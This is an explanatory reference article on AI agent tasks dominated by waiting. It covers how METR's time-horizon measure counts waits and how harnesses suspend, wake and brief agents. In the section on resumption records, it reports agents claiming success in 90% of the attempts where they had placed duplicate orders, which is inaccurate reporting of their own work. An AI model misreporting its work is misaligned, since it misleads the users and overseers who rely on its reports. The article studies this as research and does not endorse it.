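# AI agent tasks that take days but little work: waiting, persistence and the measurement of task length

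## Tasks with little work and much waiting

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task. In many of the tasks people give agents, such as correcting a program or searching the web, the agent works continuously until the task is over. Other tasks take days but involve only minutes or hours of work, because the agent has to wait for something outside its control to happen before it can continue.

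Suppose an agent looks after the machines in a workshop. It spends 10 minutes ordering a replacement part, waits three days for the delivery, then spends 20 minutes checking the part against the order and filing the papers. The effort in this task, meaning the time someone spends actively working on it, is 0.5 hours. The elapsed time, meaning the total time from the start of the task to its end, including waiting, is 72.5 hours. The remaining 72 hours are waiting time, when the task cannot advance until something outside the agent happens. This is a waiting-heavy task, meaning one whose waiting time is much larger than its effort.

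A faster agent would finish the task only slightly sooner. An agent ten times as fast would need 3 minutes in total for the order, the check and the papers, and the elapsed time would fall from 72.5 hours to 72.05.

Simulations add another clock, which shows simulated time and can jump ahead a day in one step. In a simulated workshop, the agent could place the order, the clock could jump forward three days, and the part would be there. The task would take 72.5 hours of simulated time but only the half hour of work in real time. An agent that does well in such a test has dealt with a delivery date, but its harness has not had to keep the task going for three real days.

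Project managers have long distinguished work from duration. The Project Management Institute's lexicon (PMI, 2024) defines effort as the number of labour units an activity requires and duration as the number of work periods. Work periods leave out nights and weekends, so duration can be shorter than elapsed time. The lexicon calls the total elapsed time from start to completion "cycle time".

The corresponding measures in computing are processor time and wall-clock time. *PEP 418* (Simpson, Jewett and colleagues, 2012), a design document for the programming language Python, describes processor time as a measure of the effort a processor has spent on a task. Processor time stops while a program sleeps, but wall-clock time continues. Python then had a timing function that included sleep on Windows but not on Unix, so a program that slept for most of an hour could be timed at an hour on one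 machine and a few seconds on another. The proposal introduced separate functions for the two quantities. A statement that an AI agent "ran for three days" is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify whether the time includes waiting.

### Four kinds of wait

Agents mostly wait for training runs, replies from people, deliveries and markets. These waits differ in how well the agent can predict when they will end, whether it can shorten them, and how much the world changes in the meantime.

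| Wait | Predictability | Can the agent hasten it? | What changes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Good once the run is under way | Mostly before the start, with more processors | Little outside the run, which may itself fail |
| Reply from a person | Poor, and a reply may never come | Somewhat, with a reminder or by asking someone else | The question may lapse or find another answer |
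| Delivery | Usually to within a few days | When ordering, by paying for faster carriage | Stock, prices, the need for the goods |
| Market | Very poor | No, unless its own trades move the price | The price itself, from second to second |

A training run is the computation that fits a machine-learning model to data, and it can take anything from minutes to weeks. An agent can often tell roughly how long a computing job will last from the command that starts it. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of downloading packaged software. A small base package downloads far faster than one full of libraries for graphics processors, and the command shows which is being downloaded, but an average over all past downloads ignores the difference. The paper's tests used simulated jobs averaging 35 to 55 seconds, so applying the point to a run of several days is an extrapolation.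 Long runs can also crash, and an agent that checks only at the scheduled end may find that the program stopped in the first hour.

Replies are harder to wait for, because the agent can't tell whether the other person is busy, missed the message or decided not to answer. *SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 100 monitoring tasks on imitation websites. In one, the agent must report as soon as a named contact sends a file in a chat. In 20 of the tasks, the event the agent is waiting for never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still working when the simulation ends. Real correspondence has no such end point, so somebody has to decide in advance when the agent should send a reminder and when it should give up.

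A delivery comes with an estimated date and often a tracking page, and an agent that treats the estimate as a fixed timer ignores the tracking page. Human schedulers make the same mistake. *Using Lags*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office on project schedules, warns against entering procurement as a lag, which is a gap of fixed length between two activities. A lag cannot be updated to reflect progress and is hard to monitor.

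Agents have the least influence over markets. In one *SentinelBench* task, the agent has to send a message when a share reaches at least $500, and nothing it does in its browser can affect the price. Market information also goes out of date fastest. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) sorts 76 scenarios by how quickly their information changes. Regulations and archives hardly change, bookings and forecasts change from time to time, and stock markets and competitive bidding can change within seconds or minutes. After three days, an agent can still rely on the published specification of the spare part, but not on a share price from the day of the order. The length of a wait is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent has to check again afterwards.

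### Slow work and idleness

A task can also take days because it contains days of work. Microsoft's *How Project schedules tasks behind the scenes*, a guide to the company's scheduling program, calculates duration as work divided by the number of workers, so eighty hours of work take one full-time person ten days and two people five. By contrast, adding a second agent to the spare-part task would not shorten the three days. GAO's *Lags and Leads* gives a similar example from construction, where the crew cannot strip the forms from the basement walls until the concrete has cured, and curing uses no effort or resources.

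The result of the test of adding workers depends on whose workers are added. A training run is slow work for the computing cluster, and more processors might well shorten it. For an agent that has started the run and has no more processors to give it, the same hours are waiting time. Similarly, the time a spare part spends on the road is work for the carrier's driver but waiting time for the agent. Because waiting time depends on which worker is meant, anyone who reports it for an agent has to state where the agent ends and the outside world begins.

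Much of the research on agents has used tasks that avoid this difficulty. She and colleagues point out that in coding and mathematics, a task takes roughly as long as the model spends generating text, so there is no gap between starting an action and seeing its result. By contrast, an agent can send a command to a computer cluster in a moment, but the cluster takes much longer to carry it out.

Idleness is time when the agent does nothing although the task could advance. While the concrete cures, for example, the crew can work elsewhere in the house. Suppose that half of the papers for the spare part do not depend on the part itself. If the agent fills them in during the three-day wait, it does 10 minutes of the work in that time, and the elapsed time falls from 72 hours 30 minutes to 72 hours 20 minutes. If the agent could have done this and did not, it was idle for those 10 minutes.

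Agents also make the opposite mistake of acting when they should wait. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues describe continuous action as agents' default behaviour. Agents call tools, refresh pages and look for alternatives, even when this can't speed up the event they are waiting for, such as concert tickets going on sale. Some of this activity is unavoidable if an agent relies on polling, which means checking repeatedly whether the event has happened. The rest costs money and can look like useful work in a log even though it doesn't advance the task.

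### Inside an agent during a wait

An agent consists of a language model, which takes in and generates text, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its loop of actions and manages its memory. Any test of an agent tests both together, as the definitions in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reflect. This matters for waiting because most of what happens during a wait happens in the harness.

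*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, a software agent from OpenAI. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model generates either a message to the user or a tool call, which is text that specifies an action for the harness to carry out. If the model generates a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt to the model. The loop ends when the model generates a message instead of another tool call. In the spare-part task, the model might generate a call to submit the order form. The harness would submit the form and append the confirmation number to the prompt, and the model would then tell the user that the order has been submitted.

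The prompt grows with every round, but it must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, which might omit a detail such as the confirmation number.

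Bolin also explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, which means that each one includes the whole conversation and the server does not have to store anything from the previous one. During the three days of the delivery, the servers process other people's requests and compute nothing for this task. When the harness sends the next request, the model reads the whole history from the start, with no memory of it.

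*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition the standby state and distinguishes it from the active state, in which the model processes input and generates output. In the active state, the length of the output gives the model a rough measure of time, because the seconds per token are fairly steady. At an assumed 0.02 seconds per token, 500 tokens take 10 seconds. The length of the input gives no such measure, because a user may think for an hour over five words or paste in a long document within a second. A message that the part has arrived has the same few tokens whether it comes after three minutes or three days.

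A model can therefore detect a wait only from what the surrounding system passes to it, such as a date on the delivery note, a timestamp that the harness puts before each message, or the output of a clock. Cheng and colleagues argue that without such a signal, agents by default treat the situation as unchanged since the last message. *ChronoState* (2026), a more recent project, addresses the same problem by making elapsed clock time a variable that the system supplies to the model through a hidden channel, outside the visible prompt.

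### Three questions

A measure of task length can include the wait or leave it out. The spare-part task takes half an hour of effort but three days on the calendar, about 145 times as long. The choice affects how to interpret an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The argument for leaving the wait out is that ordering a part is no harder when the carrier is slow. The argument for including it is that an agent that can do both halves of the job in one afternoon may still fail to return to the second half after three days.

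To resume a task after a wait, an agent needs a schedule or an event trigger to wake it. An event trigger would start the agent when the delivery notice arrives. The agent must also still have access to the confirmation number and the instructions for the papers. How much it must remember depends on the wording of the task. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues compare a request to report when a post passes 100 likes with a request to report when it gets 100 more likes. The agent can check the first condition by looking at the page once, but for the second it also needs the number of likes at the start, which an agent with a long history may have lost.

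Over several days, an agent may drift, moving gradually away from its assigned goal or from earlier rules and plans. It may also show a coherence failure, behaviour that contradicts its situation or its own earlier actions, such as ordering a part again on the second day when the first is already on its way. The causes must lie in the accumulated text, the harness or changes in the outside world. Elapsed time cannot cause these failures directly, because a model that receives the same prompt after three days is in the same position as after three seconds, unless the provider has replaced the model in between. An agent that sleeps while waiting for the delivery adds almost nothing to its history, while one that checks the tracking page every five minutes adds 864 checks over the same 72 hours. If both order a second part on the third day, the likely explanations differ even though the same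 amount of time has passed.

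## How measures of task horizon count waiting

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes widely cited time horizons for AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It is based on how long tasks take people, so a three-day delivery makes a task longer only if the wait is counted in the person's time.

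### From stopwatch to horizon

The calculation starts with tasks that both people and agents can attempt. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password.

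METR paid outside professionals, most with several years' experience, to do the longer tasks while being timed. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, with their screens and audio recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Across all three sets, METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. It had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each.

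The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one engineer takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as 4 hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be 5. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure.

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it measures task length. METR's David Rein explained in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that people sometimes fail because they get bored, don't know a particular tool or want to move on to a task where they are more likely to earn a bonus. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

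Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR converts the scores to successes and failures. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. For each agent, the fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match its successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

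The 50% success rate is an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 comparison of different fields, reports an average slope of roughly 0.6. The meaning of this number depends on the base of the logarithm, which must be 2. The paper equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds of success for each doubling of task length, and exp(0.25) is 1.28. A slope of 0.6 therefore means that each doubling divides the odds by exp(0.6), or 1.82. At that slope, an agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold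 gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. METR's later analysis of its modelling assumptions (2026) uses natural logarithms, for which the same slope would be about 0.87.

### Serial human labour

METR describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent runs. METR's Thomas Kwa defines it as the amount of "serial human labor" an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but their speed does not affect the horizon. A developer's statement that an agent worked unattended for a day therefore cannot be compared with a 24-hour horizon.

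Serial labour is work that a team can't finish sooner by sharing it out. METR contrasts this with a set of 1,000 mathematics problems that take an hour each. A thousand people could solve them in an hour, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. All the work of debugging a complex system counts towards the task's length, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

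A delivery can't be divided among several people either, but it isn't labour, so by Kwa's definition the three days in transit should add nothing to the length of the spare-part task. The 864 checks of the tracking page should also add little, because a different person could make each one without knowing about the others.

METR's forecasts also use working time. Kwa and colleagues treat a one-month task as 167 hours, roughly what a person works in a month, although a calendar month has about 730. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* mistakenly recalculated the forecast using a month of clock time, and its author noticed the mistake when METR's researchers replied. The author found that the correction made little difference on a logarithmic scale. But if horizons double about every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues reported, they would take about 15 months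 to grow from 167 to 730 hours.

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, version 1.1. That version has about 230 tasks, and METR reports that none is longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest tasks more often have guessed times than measured ones. Cotra cites an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, would cut the same estimate to about seven hours.

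Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer evaluation in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who estimates a task's length without timing it has to decide whether to include waits.

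### The stopwatch during a training run

Kwa's definition excludes waiting, but METR's measured times may include some. Kwa and colleagues note that the environments in the original tasks generally don't change much unless the agent acts on them, and that no task requires cooperation or competition with people or other agents. This rules out most kinds of wait, including most waits for replies, deliveries and markets.

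Some tasks still involve waiting for training runs. In RE-Bench, people fine-tune a small language model into a chatbot, use small training runs to predict good settings for a large model, or shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script. They can't tell whether a change has worked until they test it with a run.

Kwa and colleagues do not specify whether the timer pauses while such a job runs. They describe the timing in detail only for the 66 shortest tasks, where the timer starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer. RE-Bench participants had a fixed limit of eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates these tasks at eight hours. If that limit was elapsed time, the rating includes any time participants spent waiting for jobs to finish.

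The researchers also reviewed recordings of 50 attempts. They reported how much time people spent reading instructions and reminding themselves of things such as how to set up a network connection, but gave no figure for waiting. They rated the tasks for "messiness" using a list of 16 features that make real work harder than a test. The definition of one feature, real-time coordination, excludes monitoring a single training run.

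The timing rule could change the results considerably. Suppose a task consists of two hours of programming and a six-hour training run. It counts as eight hours if the stopwatch keeps going during the run, but as two if the stopwatch pauses. For an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts 35% success in the first case and 65% in the second.

Including waits in task length would stretch the upper end of the scale and make recent progress look faster if waits make up a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. They probably do, since a ten-second task leaves no time for something like training a model. If waits instead lengthened every task by the same factor, every agent's horizon would grow by that factor and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation it tried. It could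 not test for one bias that could change the doubling time, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Waits that grow with task length would be a similar bias.

METR's more recent work counts human effort separately from waiting. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants "eight hours of active human time" to shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script, a problem much like one in RE-Bench. People using the model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match the eight-hour results of people using the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. If both groups had also waited ten hours for test runs, the elapsed times would have been 14.4 and 18 hours, and the speed-up only 1.25.

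### The spare part on the curve

For an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the predicted chance of success on the spare-part task is 86% if t is the 0.5 hours of effort and 8% if t is the 72.5 hours of elapsed time. With effort, log2(4/0.5) is 3, multiplying by the slope gives 1.8, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)) is about 0.86. With elapsed time, log2(4/72.5) is about −4.18, multiplying by the slope gives −2.51, and 1/(1 + exp(2.51)) is about 0.08.

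The two times differ by a factor of 145, or just over seven doublings. Ordinary errors in estimating how long a task takes a human are far smaller. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

When task length means elapsed time, the predicted success rate also depends on how fast the carrier delivers. It would be 17% for delivery in one day and 4% for delivery in six days, although the agent does the same work in both cases. The 72.5 hours is also far longer than the longest task METR used to fit the curve, so the 8% is an extrapolation.

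The 86% is also only approximate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve to analyse 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The spare-part task is at the upper end of the 2-to-30-minute range, so halving the paperwork would probably help less than the logistic curve predicts.

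### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Some critics doubt that human time measures difficulty at all. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on METR's measure, asks whether sailing the Northwest Passage was three-fifths as hard as discovering information theory, because the first took Roald Amundsen about three years and the second took Claude Shannon about five.

Waiting is part of the problem in this example. Amundsen's ship spent its winters stuck in the ice. Leaving out the winters would shorten his three years, but it would not answer the essay's main objection, that tasks can be hard in many ways. An hour of invention is not equivalent to an hour of shovelling, even if neither includes waiting.

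A METR author replied in the comments, citing the paper's tests of whether its trend holds on other tasks, including messier ones and real problems from METR's own software. The essay's author agreed to correct a remark about these tests but still considered them too narrow to show when AI will be able to transform the world.

On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan raised a related objection. Multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same few minutes for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise because other tests already measure it. He suggested that human time might approximate the number of actions a task requires. That argument favours leaving out the wait for a delivery, which takes days but requires no action from the person waiting.

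The closest evidence in METR's own work comes from tests in which models answer questions about videos, where METR found that a video's length was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those between 30 minutes and an hour. METR then ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions and measured only the length of the parts relevant to each answer. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

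METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps. A longer delivery time doesn't add steps to an order either, although a longer video does give the model more to take in. METR excludes a test from its main comparison if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25, because length then predicts success too weakly. Researchers could apply the same criterion to waiting by using tasks that require similar work but have waits from an hour to a month. A slope near zero would mean that elapsed time is not a useful measure of difficulty for those tasks.

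### Four ways to count a wait

A measure could count all elapsed time, exclude waiting time, count resumptions or decisions, or report effort and elapsed time separately. A resumption occurs when an agent returns to its task after a wait. The table applies these measures to four invented tasks. The percentages are the curve's predictions for the same agent, with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

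| Task | Elapsed time | Time without waits | Resumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a part, receive it after three days and file the papers | 72.5 hours (8%) | 0.5 hours (86%) | 1 |
| Exchange 12 short messages with a supplier who takes six hours over each reply | 72.5 hours (8%) | 0.5 hours (86%) | 12 |
| Watch a pressure gauge until it passes a limit eight hours later, then spend five minutes shutting down the machine | 8 hours 5 minutes (35%) | 5 minutes (97%) | 1 |
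| Start a three-day training run, write six hours of test code and check the result | 72.5 hours if the code is ready in time, 78.5 if not (8% or 7%) | 6.5 hours (40%) | 1 |

**Elapsed time** is what a customer sees, and it is the right quantity for planning. It also reflects the risk of failures that a measure of effort does not capture. Over three days, a login can expire, a server can restart or the supplier can change the price.

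Elapsed time is a misleading measure of difficulty for the spare part, because the prediction varied with the carrier. A test designer could also make a five-minute exercise last a day by adding a command that pauses the program. Long waits can hide large differences in work. Kwa and colleagues recorded one software problem that took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. If both also had to wait three days, their elapsed times would differ by less than 2%.

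**Subtracting waiting time** comes closest to METR's measure of serial human labour. The spare-part task then has the same length whichever carrier the supplier uses, so results from different workshops can be compared.

Subtracting all waiting time understates the effort in the pressure gauge task. The task cannot advance until the pressure rises, so the eight hours count as waiting, but a person has to keep watching the gauge and would expect to be paid for all eight. A better measure would subtract only the time when the worker is free to leave, which would put the gauge task at 8 hours 5 minutes of effort. That figure might still be too high for an agent, because a sensor that wakes it when the pressure reaches the limit would remove the need to watch.

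Subtracting waiting time also doesn't measure how well a worker uses a wait. In the training task, the six hours of test code fit within the three-day run. An agent that writes the code during the run finishes after 72.5 hours, while one that waits for the run to end before writing it finishes after 78.5 hours. Both agents do 6.5 hours of work, but only the first would meet a 75-hour deadline.

**Counting resumptions or decisions** follows Rein's idea that the number of actions matters. It is the only one of the four measures that distinguishes the spare part order from the correspondence. The agent has to return to the order once and to the correspondence 12 times, working out where it left off each time.

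A count treats an easy step and a hard one alike. Rein describes a task from METR's set, breaking a modified version of an old cryptographic method, as demanding expertise more than a long series of actions. The gauge task also needs only one resumption, the same as the delivery, even though it takes eight hours of attention. Rein considers the number of actions very difficult to define. In particular, the count can depend on the harness. An agent that relies on polling resumes the spare-part task at every check, while one with an event trigger resumes it once. A rating of the task should therefore include only the resumptions that the task itself requires.

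**Reporting effort and elapsed time separately** keeps the information that the first two measures use. It also shows whether an agent used a wait well. For the training task, the two results would be 6.5 hours of effort over 72.5 elapsed hours and 6.5 hours of effort over 78.5 elapsed hours.

Reporting both effort and elapsed time does not give a single ranking of agents. It's unclear whether an agent that can handle ten hours of effort within a day is more capable than one that can handle two hours spread over a month. The two numbers can also mislead, because they are the same for the spare part and the correspondence. Adding the number of times the agent must resume work would distinguish these tasks, and noting whether the wait demands attention would address the gauge example. This fuller description is the safest choice for waiting-heavy tasks, because readers can calculate the simpler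 measures from it but cannot reconstruct it from any one of them.

### A model with separate terms for work and waiting

If an agent has to get every step of a task right, its chance of success shrinks with each additional step. In its comparison of different fields, METR credits Toby Ord with observing that this implies an exponential curve instead of the logistic one. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until a death or a breakdown, uses curves of this kind. METR tried one of them, the Weibull curve, on its own data and found that it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve.

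The same approach can give waiting its own term. The following model is an illustration devised for this reference, with invented numbers:

p = exp(−λa·a − λw·w) · r^k

In this formula, a is the hours of work, w is the hours of waiting and k is the number of resumptions. The rates λa and λw are the risks of failure per hour of work and per hour of waiting, and r is the chance of resuming correctly after each wait.

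For an agent that succeeds at half of all four-hour tasks without waits, λa is ln(2)/4, or 0.173 per hour. If λw is 0.001 per hour and r is 0.95, the agent's chance of success on the spare part task is the product of three factors: 0.917 for the half hour of work, 0.931 for the 72 hours of waiting and 0.95 for the single resumption. That gives 81%. An hour of waiting is far less risky than an hour of work, but the task has 144 times as many hours of waiting, so waiting lowers the chance of success almost as much as the work does.

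One success rate can't show which term caused the failures. If waiting itself were harmless and r were 0.884, the model would also predict 81% for the spare part. The two versions differ on other tasks:

| Task | Waiting carries a risk (λw = 0.001, r = 0.95) | Waiting is harmless (λw = 0, r = 0.884) |
|---|---|---|
| Spare part, 72-hour wait | 81% | 81% |
| Spare part, 144-hour wait | 75% | 81% |
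| Twelve messages, 72 hours of waiting in total | 46% | 21% |

An experiment could separate the terms by changing one quantity at a time. Removing the wait would measure λa. Doubling the wait without changing the work, as researchers have done in experiments on waiting for an event, would measure λw. Splitting the same 72 hours into 12 waits, with the same total work, would measure r.

These comparisons need very different numbers of attempts. With the usual 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level, detecting a fall from 81% to 75% takes about 830 attempts per length of wait, while detecting a fall from 81% to 46% takes about 26 per version. Researchers could therefore test resumptions with a few dozen attempts, but they would need hundreds of agents waiting in parallel to detect a small risk from waiting itself. Simulated waits would be quicker but would miss failures such as a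 server restarting overnight.

The model also assumes that r is the same after a short wait and a long one. That may be wrong, because more can change during a long wait, leaving the agent more to check. Researchers could test this by running the task with 1 and with 12 resumptions, at both 72 and 144 hours of total waiting. With r at 0.95, the success rate for 12 resumptions should be 57% of the rate for one, whatever the total wait. If the percentage is lower at 144 hours, longer waits make each resumption harder, and r in the model should fall as waits get longer.

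## How agents are suspended, woken and reminded of the task

A language model computes nothing between requests, so another program has to detect when the wait is over, start the model again and give it enough text to continue the task. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from designers describing their own systems. A few researchers have also measured the resources used while waiting, or removed one component of a system to see what changed.

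### Five ways to wait

| Method | What runs meanwhile | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking call, which returns when the job ends | The harness, holding the call open | One model call at the end | The call times out |
| Fixed sleep | The harness and a timer | One model call at the end | The agent wakes too early or too late |
| Polling | The harness, plus the model at each check | Grows with the number of checks | The agent never stops checking, or misses something between checks |
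| Scheduled wake-up | A scheduler, while the agent's own process can exit | One model call per wake-up | The machine is off at the set time |
| Event trigger | A small program that watches for the event | One model call per event | The event goes unnoticed or arrives twice |

*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) compared several of these methods in a simulation. A small model had to wait for a job lasting between 10 minutes and 24 hours and then report a code the job produced. The blocking call worked for the 10-minute job. It failed for every job of an hour or more, but only because the researchers assumed a 60-minute limit on calls; they did not measure the limits of real harnesses.

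Polling every 15 minutes used 273 tokens for the 10-minute job and 152,025 for the 24-hour job. Token use grows faster than the wait because the model rereads its growing history at each check. The totals closely fit a formula in which each check uses 124 tokens plus 30 for each earlier check. By that formula, polling throughout the 72-hour spare-part delivery would use about 1.3 million tokens at 15-minute intervals and about 11 million at five-minute intervals. When each check included only the current status, the 24-hour job used 11,881 tokens.

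A plain script that watched the job and called the model once at the end used about 205 tokens, however long the job lasted. The researchers' own design, the Agent Board, used about 920. The board is a shared table of tasks that the company Corvic built for its agents. An agent posts a task, sets a watch on it and ends its turn, after which no part of the agent keeps running. The board uses more tokens than a script because a second model, the Board Keeper, reads each event and decides which agents were waiting for it. An agent can describe what it is waiting for in ordinary prose, so nobody has to write a script for each case.

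A model that matches events to waits can miss some events. In tests on 300 invented boards, the Board Keeper never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of the 250 events that should have woken one (3.6%). A matcher based on shared keywords missed 132. No board had more than seven waiting tasks, so the error rate on busier boards is unknown.

An agent can also miss an event that happens just before it starts watching. If a training run crashes within its first second and the agent sets a watch in the next, the agent may wait for an event that has already happened. On the Agent Board, the Board Keeper therefore rechecks the events it already knows about when an agent sets a watch. *Agensh* (2026), which describes a system for up to 1,024 agents, has a similar safeguard for lost connections. When the system's listener reconnects, it fetches the messages it missed and puts them in a queue that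 survives a restart.

Systems that resend an event until they get an acknowledgement will sometimes deliver it twice. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a service for running long jobs on supercomputers, in which the agent can exit completely while its job runs. The service gives each event a fixed identifier so that the software that wakes the agent can discard repeats. The service does not guarantee that the agent's own actions in the outside world happen only once.

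If the carrier loses the parcel, no trigger fires, so an agent waiting on an event also needs a scheduled wake-up as a deadline. *Agensh* prompts any worker that has been idle for 10 minutes to continue working. This would restart a stalled agent, but over a three-day delivery it would send more than 400 prompts when there was nothing to do.

### What must survive the wait

Before language models, software engineers kept long-running programs alive with durable-execution engines, such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions. These engines log each step of a program and rebuild its state after a crash by running the code again against the log. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that this assumes the program does the same thing each time, which a language model may not. A harness can save and reuse the model's earlier outputs, but this doesn't shorten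 the history.

Hunt and colleagues argue that an agent should instead resume from a short note that it wrote for the purpose. In their pilot, a note could replace the history only when it listed the facts that the agent needed later. For the spare part, those facts might look like this:

| Field | Stored on Monday at 9:10 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain a replacement bearing for the lathe, check it against the order and file the papers |
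| Pending request | Delivery notice, owed by the carrier |
| Condition for going on | A notice that the bearing has reached the workshop |
| Deadline | Thursday 17:00, then find out what has gone wrong |
| Actions taken | Ordered one bearing from the supplier, order 4471, request key W-93 |
| Permissions | May spend up to €200 on the bearing until Friday, as approved by the workshop manager |

On Thursday at 9:10, the carrier's notice arrives and the event trigger fires. The harness checks that it has not handled this notice before, then sends the model the record and the notice. The model finds the order number, 4471, in the record, retrieves the order and compares it with the delivery. It doesn't need to spend anything, so the spending permission doesn't matter. It files the papers, and the harness closes the record. If the carrier sends the notice again in the afternoon, no open record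 will match it, so the harness won't wake the model.

Suppose the "actions taken" field is missing and the carrier is a day late. The deadline wakes the agent on Thursday at 17:00. The model's input shows that the workshop needs a bearing, that no delivery notice has come and that the agent may spend €200. It doesn't show whether anyone has ordered a bearing, so the model orders one. The supplier has no reason to treat this as a repeat, and the workshop receives one bearing on Friday and another on Monday. With the field in place, the model would have checked on order 4471 with the supplier. Forgotten orders have also caused trouble at a real café in Stockholm run by an AI agent.

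A careful agent without the field might check the supplier's list of orders before buying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested such checks with nine models on six simulated services. When an order had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of attempts. When the first request was still being processed, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of attempts.

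The request key in the record prevents this kind of duplicate. The agent sends this identifier with the order, and a service that supports such keys carries out only one order per key. In Li's experiment, making every service accept keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Both agents that made up a new key when they retried a slow request caused a duplicate, while none that reused the original key did. The harness should therefore save the key before it sends the order, because if it waits for the confirmation and crashes in between, the order exists but the key is lost. The agent's report is unlikely to reveal the duplicate, because agents in the experiment reported success in 90% of the attempts in which they caused one.

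The permissions field can also go out of date. The manager may cancel the repair on Wednesday, so an agent that needs to spend money on Thursday should confirm the approval first. The record should name the person to ask.

### Agenda items and waiting records

*Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that keeps future work in an agenda. Each item has a trigger, either a clock time or an event. When the trigger fires, the system opens a new session with its own record of what the agent did. The system sends the results to the user's home screen or to a particular earlier session, or it runs the item silently. For the spare part, one item could respond to the delivery notice and another could check at 17:00 on Thursday, with both reporting to the session that placed the order.

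The designers reason that background work becomes hard to follow unless it is reported somewhere visible. They did not test this. Their experiments measured whether saved experience from earlier tasks improved performance on later ones, and none compared the system with and without its agenda.

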